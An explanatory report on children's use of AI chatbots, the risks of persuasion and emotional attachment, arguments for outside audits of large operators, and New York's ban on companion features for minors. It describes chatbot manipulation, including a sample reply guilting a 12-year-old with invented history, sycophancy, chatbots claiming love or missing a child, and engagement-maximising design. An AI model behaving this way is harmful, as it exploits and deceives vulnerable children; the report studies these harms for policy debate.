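# AI systems used by millions of children: the risk of persuasion and attachment, and the case for outside scrutiny

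## How children use AI systems and what counts as influence

Conversational AI systems are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Children (anyone under 18) use them for homework, jokes, stories, health questions and company. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, build most of the models behind these systems, so a change to one model can alter millions of children's conversations at once. Some people worry that such systems could shift what children believe and choose, and that children could grow attached to software in ways that hurt them. People who share these worries disagree about the remedy. Some want outsiders to examine any system that reaches very many children. Others would ban particular features, such as a chatbot telling users it loves them, even in a product with few users. Others would leave the matter to parents and companies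 until someone shows that the systems cause harm.

### The systems children use

The most common kind of system is the general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A child can ask it to explain fractions and, a minute later, whether her best friend is angry with her.

A companion chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. On Character.AI, users talk with invented personas, celebrities and anime figures, or create their own characters. Robb records in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links to teenagers' suicides.

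AI tutors have a narrower purpose. Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, prompts a pupil through a maths problem step by step. Talking toys bring the same technology to children who cannot yet read. Grem, a plush toy from the company Curio, holds spoken conversations through a built-in microphone and speaker. Some assistants, such as Snapchat's My AI, are built into apps that children open for other reasons. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, described Meta AI as appearing in Instagram's direct messages among the accounts of real friends.

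These categories overlap. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, concludes that lawmakers gain little by separating companion apps from chatbots that people use for company, since both rest on the same kind of model and share many design features. The wording of a law still has a large effect on which systems it covers. Of two bills before Virginia's legislature in 2026, one covered only systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for example by keeping a user's history and asking unprompted questions. The other defined a chatbot broadly enough to include ChatGPT.

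### How a chatbot produces a reply

Suppose an 11-year-old types that nobody sat with her at lunch. Software splits her message into short pieces of text called tokens and passes them to a large language model, a program with billions of numbers that developers have tuned on books, websites and other writing. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice is partly random, two children who type the same words may get different replies. JCOTS points out that even developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will respond.

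After this first training, a model can continue a text but has no consistent style. It might follow the girl's message with another line of a lonely diary. In a second stage, developers give it a style using sample conversations written by people and raters' comparisons of pairs of replies. They adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more probable, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters often like warmth and agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user and flatter them.

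Companies also deliberately shape their chatbots' character. JCOTS reports that OpenAI trains its models to be empathetic and engaging. Google blocks its chatbot from simulating intimacy or expressing personal needs when the user is a minor. Most products also add written instructions that the user never sees, so the same model can be a patient tutor in one app and a jealous vampire in another. If a chatbot has a relational style, meaning it presents itself as a friend with feelings and commitments, someone either chose that style or failed to rule it out.

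The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The product adds memory by saving old chats, or short notes about the user, and feeding them to the model with the new message. This lets a chatbot ask the girl the next day how lunch went, or a tutoring system take into account that she confuses numerators and denominators. But it also lets a system fit its tone and arguments to one child, and a question about yesterday's lunch looks like a sign that someone has been thinking about her. JCOTS lists this kind of personalisation among the design features that may contribute to manipulation, but acknowledges that little evidence yet links any such feature to harm across a whole population.

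### How many children, and for what

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) has the fullest recent American figures, from a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Eighty-six percent had used AI in some form, and 24 percent used it daily. Sixty-seven percent had used chatbots, rising from 58 percent at ages 9 to 12 to 71 percent at 13 to 15 and 77 percent at 16 and 17. There are about four million Americans in each year of age, so 67 percent is roughly 24 million children. Thirty-eight percent had used AI learning tools such as Khanmigo. When asked which AI they used most, 40 percent named ChatGPT and 24 percent named one of Google's tools.

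A second survey from the Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, found that 36 percent of 9-year-olds, 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Forty-seven percent of teenagers and 26 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds used one every week. These figures cover only free time, so the lower total for younger children does not mean that use fell after March. Only 11 percent of teenage users and 15 percent of younger users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

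Children use AI systems mostly for practical tasks or for fun. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), and found that 64 percent used chatbots. Fifty-seven percent had used them to search for information, 54 percent to get help with schoolwork and 47 percent for fun. Only 16 percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. About half of the teenagers' parents said their child used chatbots, so a fair number did not know that their child did.

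That 12 percent is well below the share in Common Sense Media's survey, where 37 percent of young AI users, or about 32 percent of all the children surveyed, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. The surveys were some months apart and covered different ages, but wording probably explains much of the gap. A child who once asked AI how to word an apology has discussed a personal problem but may not think she received emotional support. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 5 percent chose a chatbot.

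All these numbers also depend on children knowing when they are using AI. The British *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) quotes a 10-year-old girl as saying, "Maybe I do and do not know that I am."

### What counts as a companion

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) is the source of an often-cited statistic that 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions as of spring 2025. The Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that 52 percent of teenagers in the same survey used them regularly, meaning several times a month or more. Other surveys that seem to measure much the same thing found far lower figures.

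| Source | Who answered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever used an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Robb | Same survey | Used companions for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, autumn 2025 | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| DIGIT, reporting research by the regulator Ofcom | UK, 8–17, published 2026 | Used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% |
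| JCOTS, citing Pew | US, 13–17, 2025 | Used Character.AI | 9% |

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend mostly on how "companion" is defined. The 2025 questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and its instructions excluded homework helpers and assistants that just answer questions, as Robb's slides show. ChatGPT and Claude still counted if a teenager used them in a companionable way, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), and each respondent had to decide what that meant. Fewer than half of those who said they had used a companion reported using it for anything social. The 72 percent figure therefore overstates how many teenagers have an AI friend. The 9 percent figure is too low because it leaves out everyone who confides in ChatGPT. A rule that covered only dedicated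 companion apps would reach a share of teenagers much closer to 9 percent than to 72 percent.

### Persuasion, manipulation, attachment and dependence

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication, whether or not the means are fair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, draws the standard distinction for AI systems between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a kind of manipulation.

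Suppose a 12-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to give up swimming because training is no longer fun. It replies, "What changed? You mentioned that the season ends in five weeks. You could finish it and then decide, and your coach may know of a later group." When she writes that she has made up her mind, it answers, "But I've been cheering for you all year! I'd be heartbroken. Kids who quit always regret it."

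Both messages push her towards staying. The first gives her things to check and weigh. The second appeals to her guilt, using a year of cheering that never took place and a false generalisation about children who quit. The shift from one to the other within a few lines is realistic. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames a client's body in the same session.

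Persuasion by fair means can also cause harm. If the girl has a shoulder injury that nobody has noticed, the sensible first message might lead her to make it worse. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Their definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, so they can apply even if nobody at the company wanted the girl to keep swimming. They also cover reinforcing a belief as well as changing one, so a sycophantic chatbot can persuade a child simply by agreeing with her.

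Emotional attachment is a bond a child feels with an AI system, shown by seeking it out for comfort and being distressed at losing it. Dependence is use that a child finds hard to stop and that displaces sleep, schoolwork or other relationships. Either can occur alone. A 6-year-old may love a talking bear and still sleep well, and a 16-year-old may be unable to start an essay without ChatGPT but feel no attachment to it. Surveys tend to measure these only in part. In Common Sense Media's March data, 20 percent of young AI users, and 42 percent of daily users, said a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard. Those answers indicate how hard stopping would be, but not whether AI use had displaced anything.

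### What develops between 4 and 17

If manipulation exploits weaknesses in reasoning, then what counts as manipulation depends partly on the listener's age. Some defences appear early. Preschoolers already prefer to learn from a person who has been right before, and by 4 or 5 most children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Recognising motives takes longer, and children usually begin to understand that an advertisement is meant to sell them something at around 7 or 8. For years afterwards, they may not apply this knowledge unless an adult prompts them. A chatbot gives them fewer cues than an advertisement does, because its helpful and self-serving answers have the same friendly tone.

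Children's ability to judge sources keeps improving through the teens. JCOTS notes that in the 2025 companion survey, 13- and 14-year-olds trusted chatbots' information more readily than older teenagers did. In Common Sense Media's March survey, only 35 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. This is a crude measure of understanding, because current systems often can. Children need to know that these systems sometimes fail while sounding just as sure.

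People do not learn to tell minds from machines just by growing up. In their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount that young children talk about clouds as if clouds had intentions, and that adults who watch triangles move around a screen describe a chase or a fight. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for sensing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds, and argue that knowing the speaker is a computer may not be enough to prevent it. Teenagers seem more willing to attribute thought than feeling to AI companions. Of 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18 in Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 56 percent believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77 percent rejected the idea that they can feel.

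Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) writes in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion mature before those that restrain impulses and plan ahead. Adolescents can reason well about a neutral question and then take risks when social feedback or an immediate reward is involved. In the same years they turn from parents towards peers and grow more sensitive to acceptance and rejection. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that quarrels and embarrassments with peers teach them to repair friendships and revise mistaken beliefs, and that a chatbot that is always available and nearly always agreeable could take away some of that practice. The argument draws on studies of adolescents among other people, and there is no research yet on how years of chatbot use affect these skills.

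Age is a rough guide to how easily a child can be swayed. The American Psychological Association, which JCOTS quotes, warns that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity", and that temperament, isolation, trauma and mental health all affect how an adolescent reacts to the same content. A lonely 16-year-old may be easier to sway than a cheerful 10-year-old.

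## The case that scale itself justifies outside scrutiny

Some people hold that a chatbot with ten million child users needs external scrutiny because of that number alone. External scrutiny means examination by people the operator does not control, such as regulators, auditors, researchers and courts. On this view, nobody has to show first that the chatbot has hurt a child. Inspectors likewise test a town's water even when nobody is ill, because a fault would reach every tap before any household could trace the cause.

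### UNICEF's three signals

Vosloo and Aptel (2025) made a version of this argument in *Beyond algorithms*, written for UNICEF Innocenti, the research office of the UN children's agency. They point to three "signals" of how AI may change childhood: global scaling, persuasive capability, and personalities that take the initiative.

Chatbots spread quickly through apps that children already have. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, and India soon became the assistant's largest market. Google announced that it would offer Gemini to children under 13 with a parent's permission. In Britain, the share of 13- to 18-year-olds who had used generative AI rose from 37 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2024, according to a National Literacy Trust survey that Vosloo and Aptel cite.

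Vosloo and Aptel's evidence on persuasion comes from an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies while posing as human users. The researchers tailored the replies to each person's apparent age, gender and politics, and reported that the replies were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Vosloo and Aptel acknowledge that the study did not involve children.

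On personality, they too note that raters like flattery, and they add that companion apps already message users first. They expect general-purpose chatbots to start sending unprompted check-ins as well. The three trends could reinforce one another. A chatbot that flatters a child and remembers what she says can get her to reveal more about herself, which it can use the next time it tries to persuade her. They also point out that most children never gave informed consent to any of this.

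Vosloo and Aptel ask for regulatory oversight, ways for families to seek redress, limits on persuasive techniques, and outright bans on some uses. The case for limits and bans doesn't depend on the number of users, because a feature that is too dangerous for children is too dangerous even in an app with 500 users. The narrower argument from scale is that when one company's decisions affect millions of children, someone outside the company should be able to check them.

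At least one developer accepts part of the premise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. The passage is about users in general, not children specifically. Anthropic's response is to train Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. The company also concedes that training is imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as intended, and it hopes to make its own conduct easier for outsiders to trust. Anyone who accepts both the outsized effect and the imperfect training has a reason to want outside scrutiny.

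In this debate, "scale" means both the number of children one system reaches and the effects of their all using the same system. People who appeal to scale are usually making several claims at once. Some justify outside scrutiny, while others only give the operator a reason to be careful.

### Small shifts across a population

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that a small risk spread over many people can cause more illness than a large risk confined to a few. He compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. The whole range of readings was higher in London, and as a result many more Londoners had dangerously high blood pressure.

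The same reasoning applies to a trait such as loneliness. Suppose ten million children take a loneliness test and their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Psychologists worry about any child who scores more than two standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out scores are). That is 2.28 percent of children, or about 228,000. Now suppose a chatbot makes every child lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation. A child at the 50th percentile would move only to the old 54th percentile, and her parents would probably notice nothing. But 2.87 percent of children would now be above the cut-off, about 60,000 more than before.

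The tenth of a standard deviation is an invented figure, and the effect could go the other way. If the chatbot made every child less lonely by the same amount, about 49,000 children would drop below the cut-off. Harm can also occur without a change in the average. If the chatbot helped some children and hurt others, so that the average stayed the same but the standard deviation grew by 5 percent, about 57,000 more children would rise above the cut-off.

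This argument is about total exposure, so it doesn't depend on one system being dominant. Ten chatbots with a million children each would produce the same 60,000 cases if each had the same effect. The argument applies equally to breakfast cereal or school starting times. By itself, it supports caution and good research, but not special scrutiny of large operators.

Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, once nearly all children use similar chatbots, comparing one child with another will reveal little about the chatbots' effects. Researchers would instead need to compare children who had received different versions of a system, which they cannot do without the operator's help.

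### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of every million. If 1,000 children each have one conversation a day, the operator can expect one such reply about every three years. With ten million children it can expect ten a day, and the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000.

Tests before release cannot rule out failures this rare. An operator that runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous reply can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At ten million conversations a day, there could still be nearly 10,000 dangerous replies daily. Drug trials with a few thousand patients miss rare side effects for the same reason, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug is on sale.

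Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put this at 1.2 million people, out of more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

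The suicide estimate covers users of all ages, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for children. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since in any group of 800 million people, some will be suicidal and some of those will tell a chatbot. The detection method also makes mistakes. OpenAI compared it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a test that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of healthy people would flag about 100 of them for every person who was ill. The company warned that its figures might change significantly as its methods and users changed, so 0.15 percent is best read as a rough estimate for October 2025.

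OpenAI reported that a new version of its chatbot had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65 percent, but did not give the rate itself. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated graders judged 91 percent of the new version's replies acceptable, up from 77 percent. The remaining 9 percent is not the everyday failure rate, since OpenAI picked those conversations because models tend to fail on them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these figures whether a thousand people in distress a week, or a hundred thousand, received a reply that the company itself would call wrong.

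Rare cases also force a choice about whom to protect. Anthropic asks its model to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because the model's replies are "more like policies than individual choices". The model should refuse some high-risk requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. It can answer other requests even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little damage. Anthropic wrote this mainly about misuse, but the exercise also works for vulnerable children. If 1,000 teenagers ask how little a person can eat and survive, most may be doing biology homework and a few may be starving themselves. A full answer would help the first group but endanger the second.

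Every large operator therefore has a reason to be careful and to keep monitoring its system after release. The case for outside scrutiny is that a company can currently decide in private how many bad replies to a few children it will accept for the sake of useful replies to the rest. Regulators make that sort of decision for medicines, and they usually have to give reasons for it.

### Errors that reach everyone at once

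Suppose a million children each have a different adviser, and each adviser has a 1 percent chance of telling the child that antibiotics cure colds. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, about 10,000 children will be misled. The number will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. Now suppose all the children use a single system that has a 1 percent chance of making the mistake, and that will make it with every child if it makes it at all. The expected number of misled children is still 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

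A real chatbot is somewhere in between, because its replies are partly random and depend on how a child words the question. The correlation between one child's outcome and another's is 0 for independent advisers and 1 for the single system, and even a small correlation makes the number of children misled vary much more. The standard deviation of that number is about 100 children at a correlation of 0 and about 10,000 at 0.01.

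Correlated errors may be worse than independent ones even when the expected number is the same, because a false belief is harder to correct when everyone shares it. A girl who thinks antibiotics cure colds may hear otherwise from a friend who had a different adviser, but not if all her friends asked the same system. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" in ways that may be harder to correct. But an operator that finds an error can fix it for everyone with one update, while nobody could retrain a million separate advisers. Whether a single system is safer than many therefore depends on whether someone catches its mistakes quickly.

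Competition would limit the damage if different companies' models made different mistakes. With ten independent systems serving 100,000 children each, there is practically no chance that all million children would hear the same falsehood. The evidence on whether different models' mistakes are independent is mixed.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies per request from each model. It converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent, depending on the pair. Most replies to a request for a metaphor about time clustered around "time is a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

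Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that such scores make models look more alike than they are. Two replies to the same request share a subject and format even when their ideas differ, and such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 71 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two models had the same idea. Some of the likeness was real, because pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and that changing the prompt reliably made replies more diverse. Even so, 80.5 percent of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models featured a river.

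Neither team compared the models with people, whose answers may be just as similar. They also didn't test whether models share factual errors or give the same bad advice, which matters more for children. At most, the studies make it plausible that switching to a rival's chatbot gives less variety than one might hope. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagined a more extreme outcome, in which machines hold most of society's persuasive power and human beliefs become "highly correlated with those of machines". People's beliefs might then depend on the few who run the systems. Burtell and Woodside were speculating about future AI and offered no measurements.

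Correlated errors are a good reason for outside scrutiny because their harm depends on how soon someone finds them, and outside reviewers help find them sooner. Scrutiny also costs less per child when one system serves many children. Suppose an independent audit, in which an outside body formally checks whether an operator meets set requirements, costs $1 million. That is 10 cents a child for a chatbot with ten million child users, and $1,000 a child for one with 1,000. If several apps run on the same model, auditors could test the model once and then examine what each app adds.

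### Learning from millions of conversations

A large operator can learn much faster than a small one what holds children's attention. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company gives half its users one version of a product and the other half a different version, then compares a result such as minutes per session. The more users it has, the smaller the difference it can detect. Suppose sessions average 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. By the usual statistical standards, a test on 1,000 children would reliably detect a difference of about three and a half minutes. A test on ten million would detect a difference of about two seconds. The larger company can try hundreds of small changes to wording, timing or tone and keep every one that makes children stay a little longer.

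Burtell and Woodside describe how a system could do something similar within a single conversation by drafting many replies and sending the one it predicts will be most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among speeches from a team of writers. A chatbot can also fit a restaurant recommendation to one person, whereas a celebrity advertising the restaurant has to give everyone the same message. The chatbot never tires, and its operator can use what worked in other conversations to improve the next one. Burtell and Woodside also give reasons AI might be less persuasive than people, including its lack of a body and many people's distrust of new technology.

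Their closest real example is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for the number of turns per session. In the developers' own study, sessions averaged 23 turns, against nine in text conversations between people. Xiaoice had 660 million users from 2014 to 2020, but the figures do not separate children from adults. This is evidence that a company has made long conversations a design goal, but not that those conversations harmed anyone.

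The same methods can make a product safer. For its 2025 update, OpenAI defined a problem, measured it, consulted outside clinicians, retrained the model and measured again. By OpenAI's estimate, this cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80 percent. A company with a few thousand users would have had too few such conversations to learn from.

Size therefore makes an operator better at reaching whatever goal it sets, whether that is longer sessions, higher user ratings or fewer children in distress. Askell and Carlsmith write that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests "to their long-term detriment", and that Anthropic does not want Claude to be like that. They also say that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. A parent who uses a chatbot cannot tell whether the company put users' long-term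 interests or its own commercial success first when the two conflicted. This supports outside scrutiny that requires large operators to disclose what they measure, what they try to increase and which experiments they run on children. The argument would be weak if operators turned out not to optimise for children's attention, but outsiders would need much the same disclosures to find that out.

### Conversations that only the operator can see

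A parent may read one child's chats and a teacher may hear about a few more, but neither can tell whether a strange reply was a fluke or whether thousands of children saw it that week. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more likely to praise children for skipping meals, and 1 in 500 of its ten million child users gets such a reply. Most parents of those 20,000 children would know of one case at most.

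The operator has data that outsiders lack. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and they give this as a reason for Claude to follow the company's guidelines. OpenAI likewise based its suicide estimate on data from ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) analysed messages on the company's consumer plans and reported growth by users' inferred age. The company could presumably also infer ages to estimate how many of the users who show signs of suicidal planning are under 18.

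According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, some parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT through parental controls. An alert may help a parent protect one child, but it doesn't show how many other children are in the same position.

Outside researchers can already open test accounts and pose as 13-year-olds, and families can bring chat logs to court. These methods can prove that a chatbot is capable of a certain failure, but they rarely show how often it happens. Access to real conversations would show the frequency, but it would intrude somewhat on children's privacy. A girl who confided in a chatbot did not agree to let a government official read what she wrote. Operators could limit the intrusion by publishing counts, or by letting auditors run searches on the company's own computers without seeing names.

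A chatbot's conversations are just as private when it has 500 users as when it has millions, but at the smaller size there may be only one bad case and no pattern to find. Among millions of users there can be a clear pattern that only the operator can see, and the operator may lose money by revealing it. This is the most direct of the five arguments for outside scrutiny. Even if a company is careful, that doesn't give parents a way to check what it reports.

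### Television and textbooks

Chatbots are harder for the public to check than television and textbooks, which also reached millions of children. A popular programme can shift attitudes slightly across a whole country, and a mistake in a textbook reaches every pupil who uses it. But the content of those media was public and the same for everyone. A mother who watched an episode of *Sesame Street* knew what every other child watching it had seen. A historian who found a wrong date in a textbook could write to the publisher, and anyone with the book could confirm the mistake. Chatbot conversations differ from child to child, so a mother who reads her daughter's learns little about what the boy next door has read, even if both children use the same product.

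Those media have also faced outside scrutiny, so the comparison is no reason to scrutinise chatbot companies less. Some American states review textbooks in public before schools can buy them with state money, and in 1990 Congress limited advertising during children's television programmes.

Social media feeds are a better comparison for the sceptic. As Vosloo and Aptel note, algorithms have for years chosen what each child sees online, so chatbots are not the first medium to show every child something different. Chatbots still differ in degree, because a feed mostly selects posts that other people can also find, while a chatbot writes a new reply for one child in a private conversation. The precedent also helps the sceptic only if outsiders have had enough access to social media companies' data, and researchers who study children's use of those platforms have complained for years of too little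 access.

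## The case for banning features that build attachment, whatever the scale

Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely girl that it loves her and begs her not to log off. People who want to ban such features think the company has wronged her in the same way whether it has a thousand child users or ten million. On this view, lawmakers should decide what chatbots may not say or do to children and apply those rules to every operator.

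A rule that applied only above some large number of users would also miss many products built for companionship, since few of them have anywhere near as many users as ChatGPT. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites a count of at least 337 companion products earning money worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025.

### Why supporters blame the design

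Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025) reprinted an open letter signed by about 1,200 people, including dozens of leading figures in psychiatry. Like Neugnot-Cerioli, the signatories fear that an agreeable chatbot will replace practice with real people, and they add that children learn empathy and how to control their emotions through their attachments. They want a ban on companion products for everyone under 18, and on AI "friends", "partners" and "playmates". They also want operators to switch off long-term memory by default. The letter's evidence is a survey, press reports and product tests, none of which followed children long enough to show that chatbots replace practice with real people.

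Claypool objects that the relationship can only go one way. A chatbot can produce words of love and concern, but a child who is attached to it can never meet it or have her affection returned. Claypool thinks this frustration may be dangerous, and cites a study that found suicidal thoughts were more common among people in unhappy romantic relationships than among single people. Applying that result to chatbots is conjecture.

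Claypool also lists 11 suicides that lawsuits or press reports attribute to chatbots. Four were of children aged 13 to 17. Two of these children had used Character.AI and two had used ChatGPT. The lawsuits only make allegations, and a list of deaths can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. But the list does explain why campaigners want rules that cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

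Common Sense Media helped develop New York's bill on chatbots and children. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called for "clear feature-based guardrails". This demand is milder than the psychiatrists', because a child could still use any chatbot whose operator had removed the unsafe features.

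### Consent and deception

The argument from consent is that a person can agree to a relationship only if they understand what the other party is, are free to leave, and have some idea of what will happen next. Claypool cites an American Psychological Association warning that teenagers may struggle to tell simulated emotions from real ones. An app that sends "I miss you" to a child who has stayed away makes leaving feel unkind. The company can also change the companion's personality overnight. A parent's permission to use the product doesn't fully solve this, because a parent can hardly agree to a friendship on the child's behalf.

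Children also love teddy bears and characters in books, and nobody asks whether they consented to the attachment. Supporters of a ban can answer that a bear doesn't talk back, and that no company adjusts it to hold the child's attention longer. Their argument is still much weaker for a 17-year-old who understands what a chatbot is than for a 6-year-old who doesn't.

The argument from deception applies at any age. Character.AI once advertised "AI that feels alive", and Replika's website offers a companion "who cares". Claypool is sure that such products feel nothing, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A company deceives a child if it lets its chatbot tell her "I missed you today" without good evidence that the chatbot did. The claim is also false, because the model did nothing on her behalf between conversations and so could not have noticed that she was away.

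Most of the teenage users in Bangor University's survey saw through such claims. Claypool answers that people who know better may set that knowledge aside while they chat, as the product encourages them to do. Even if most teenagers are never fooled, the claims can still fool a minority, who may be the loneliest.

### Why supporters don't want to rely on audits

Claypool describes a pattern in which companies build products to be as engaging as possible and tone them down only after people get hurt. Replika removed intimate chat after Italian authorities began investigating possible harm to children. Character.AI changed its characters after a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o after reports of harm to users. An audit of any of these products a year after launch would have come too late for some of those users.

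This objection applies only to audits that come late. The psychiatrists also ask for independent safety testing before launch, and California's Adam's Law combines limits on manipulation with risk assessments and independent audits. Someone would also have to check that operators obey a ban. The deeper disagreement is about what an outside examiner may decide. An auditor who weighs harms against benefits might conclude that a little simulated affection does most children no harm, and supporters of a ban don't want auditors to be able to allow it on those grounds.

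### What New York prohibits

New York has put this view into law. The state Assembly unanimously passed the bill, S9051B, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Steyer as calling it the strongest law of its kind in the country. China has gone further in one respect by banning virtual partners and relatives for minors.

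The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT fits that description, and so does a talking toy. The law has no minimum number of users. Unless an operator has established by an approved method that a user is an adult, its system may not do any of the following:

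- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks;
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
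- use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature;
- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way that the attorney general specifies by regulation;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
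- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Hardly anyone defends chatbots that encourage self-harm or send children sexual material. The dispute is about the rules on emotion, opinion, praise and memory, which affect many ordinary uses. A 12-year-old might practise French with a chatbot that plays a waiter, which would break a rule against playing fictional human characters. If the chatbot called itself her tutor, it would break a rule against implying a professional relationship.

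The law exempts customer service systems and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. Schools get no exemption, but a tutoring program that discussed only algebra might qualify as research or technical assistance, though the wording leaves that unclear.

Adults also get the child's version until they establish their age. Users can declare that they are minors, but an operator can't accept a user's word that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of age assurance (establishing or estimating a user's age). At least one must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

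The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the operator's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Public Citizen's model law sets lower penalties, $2,500 per violation or $7,500 if intentional, but would also let families sue.

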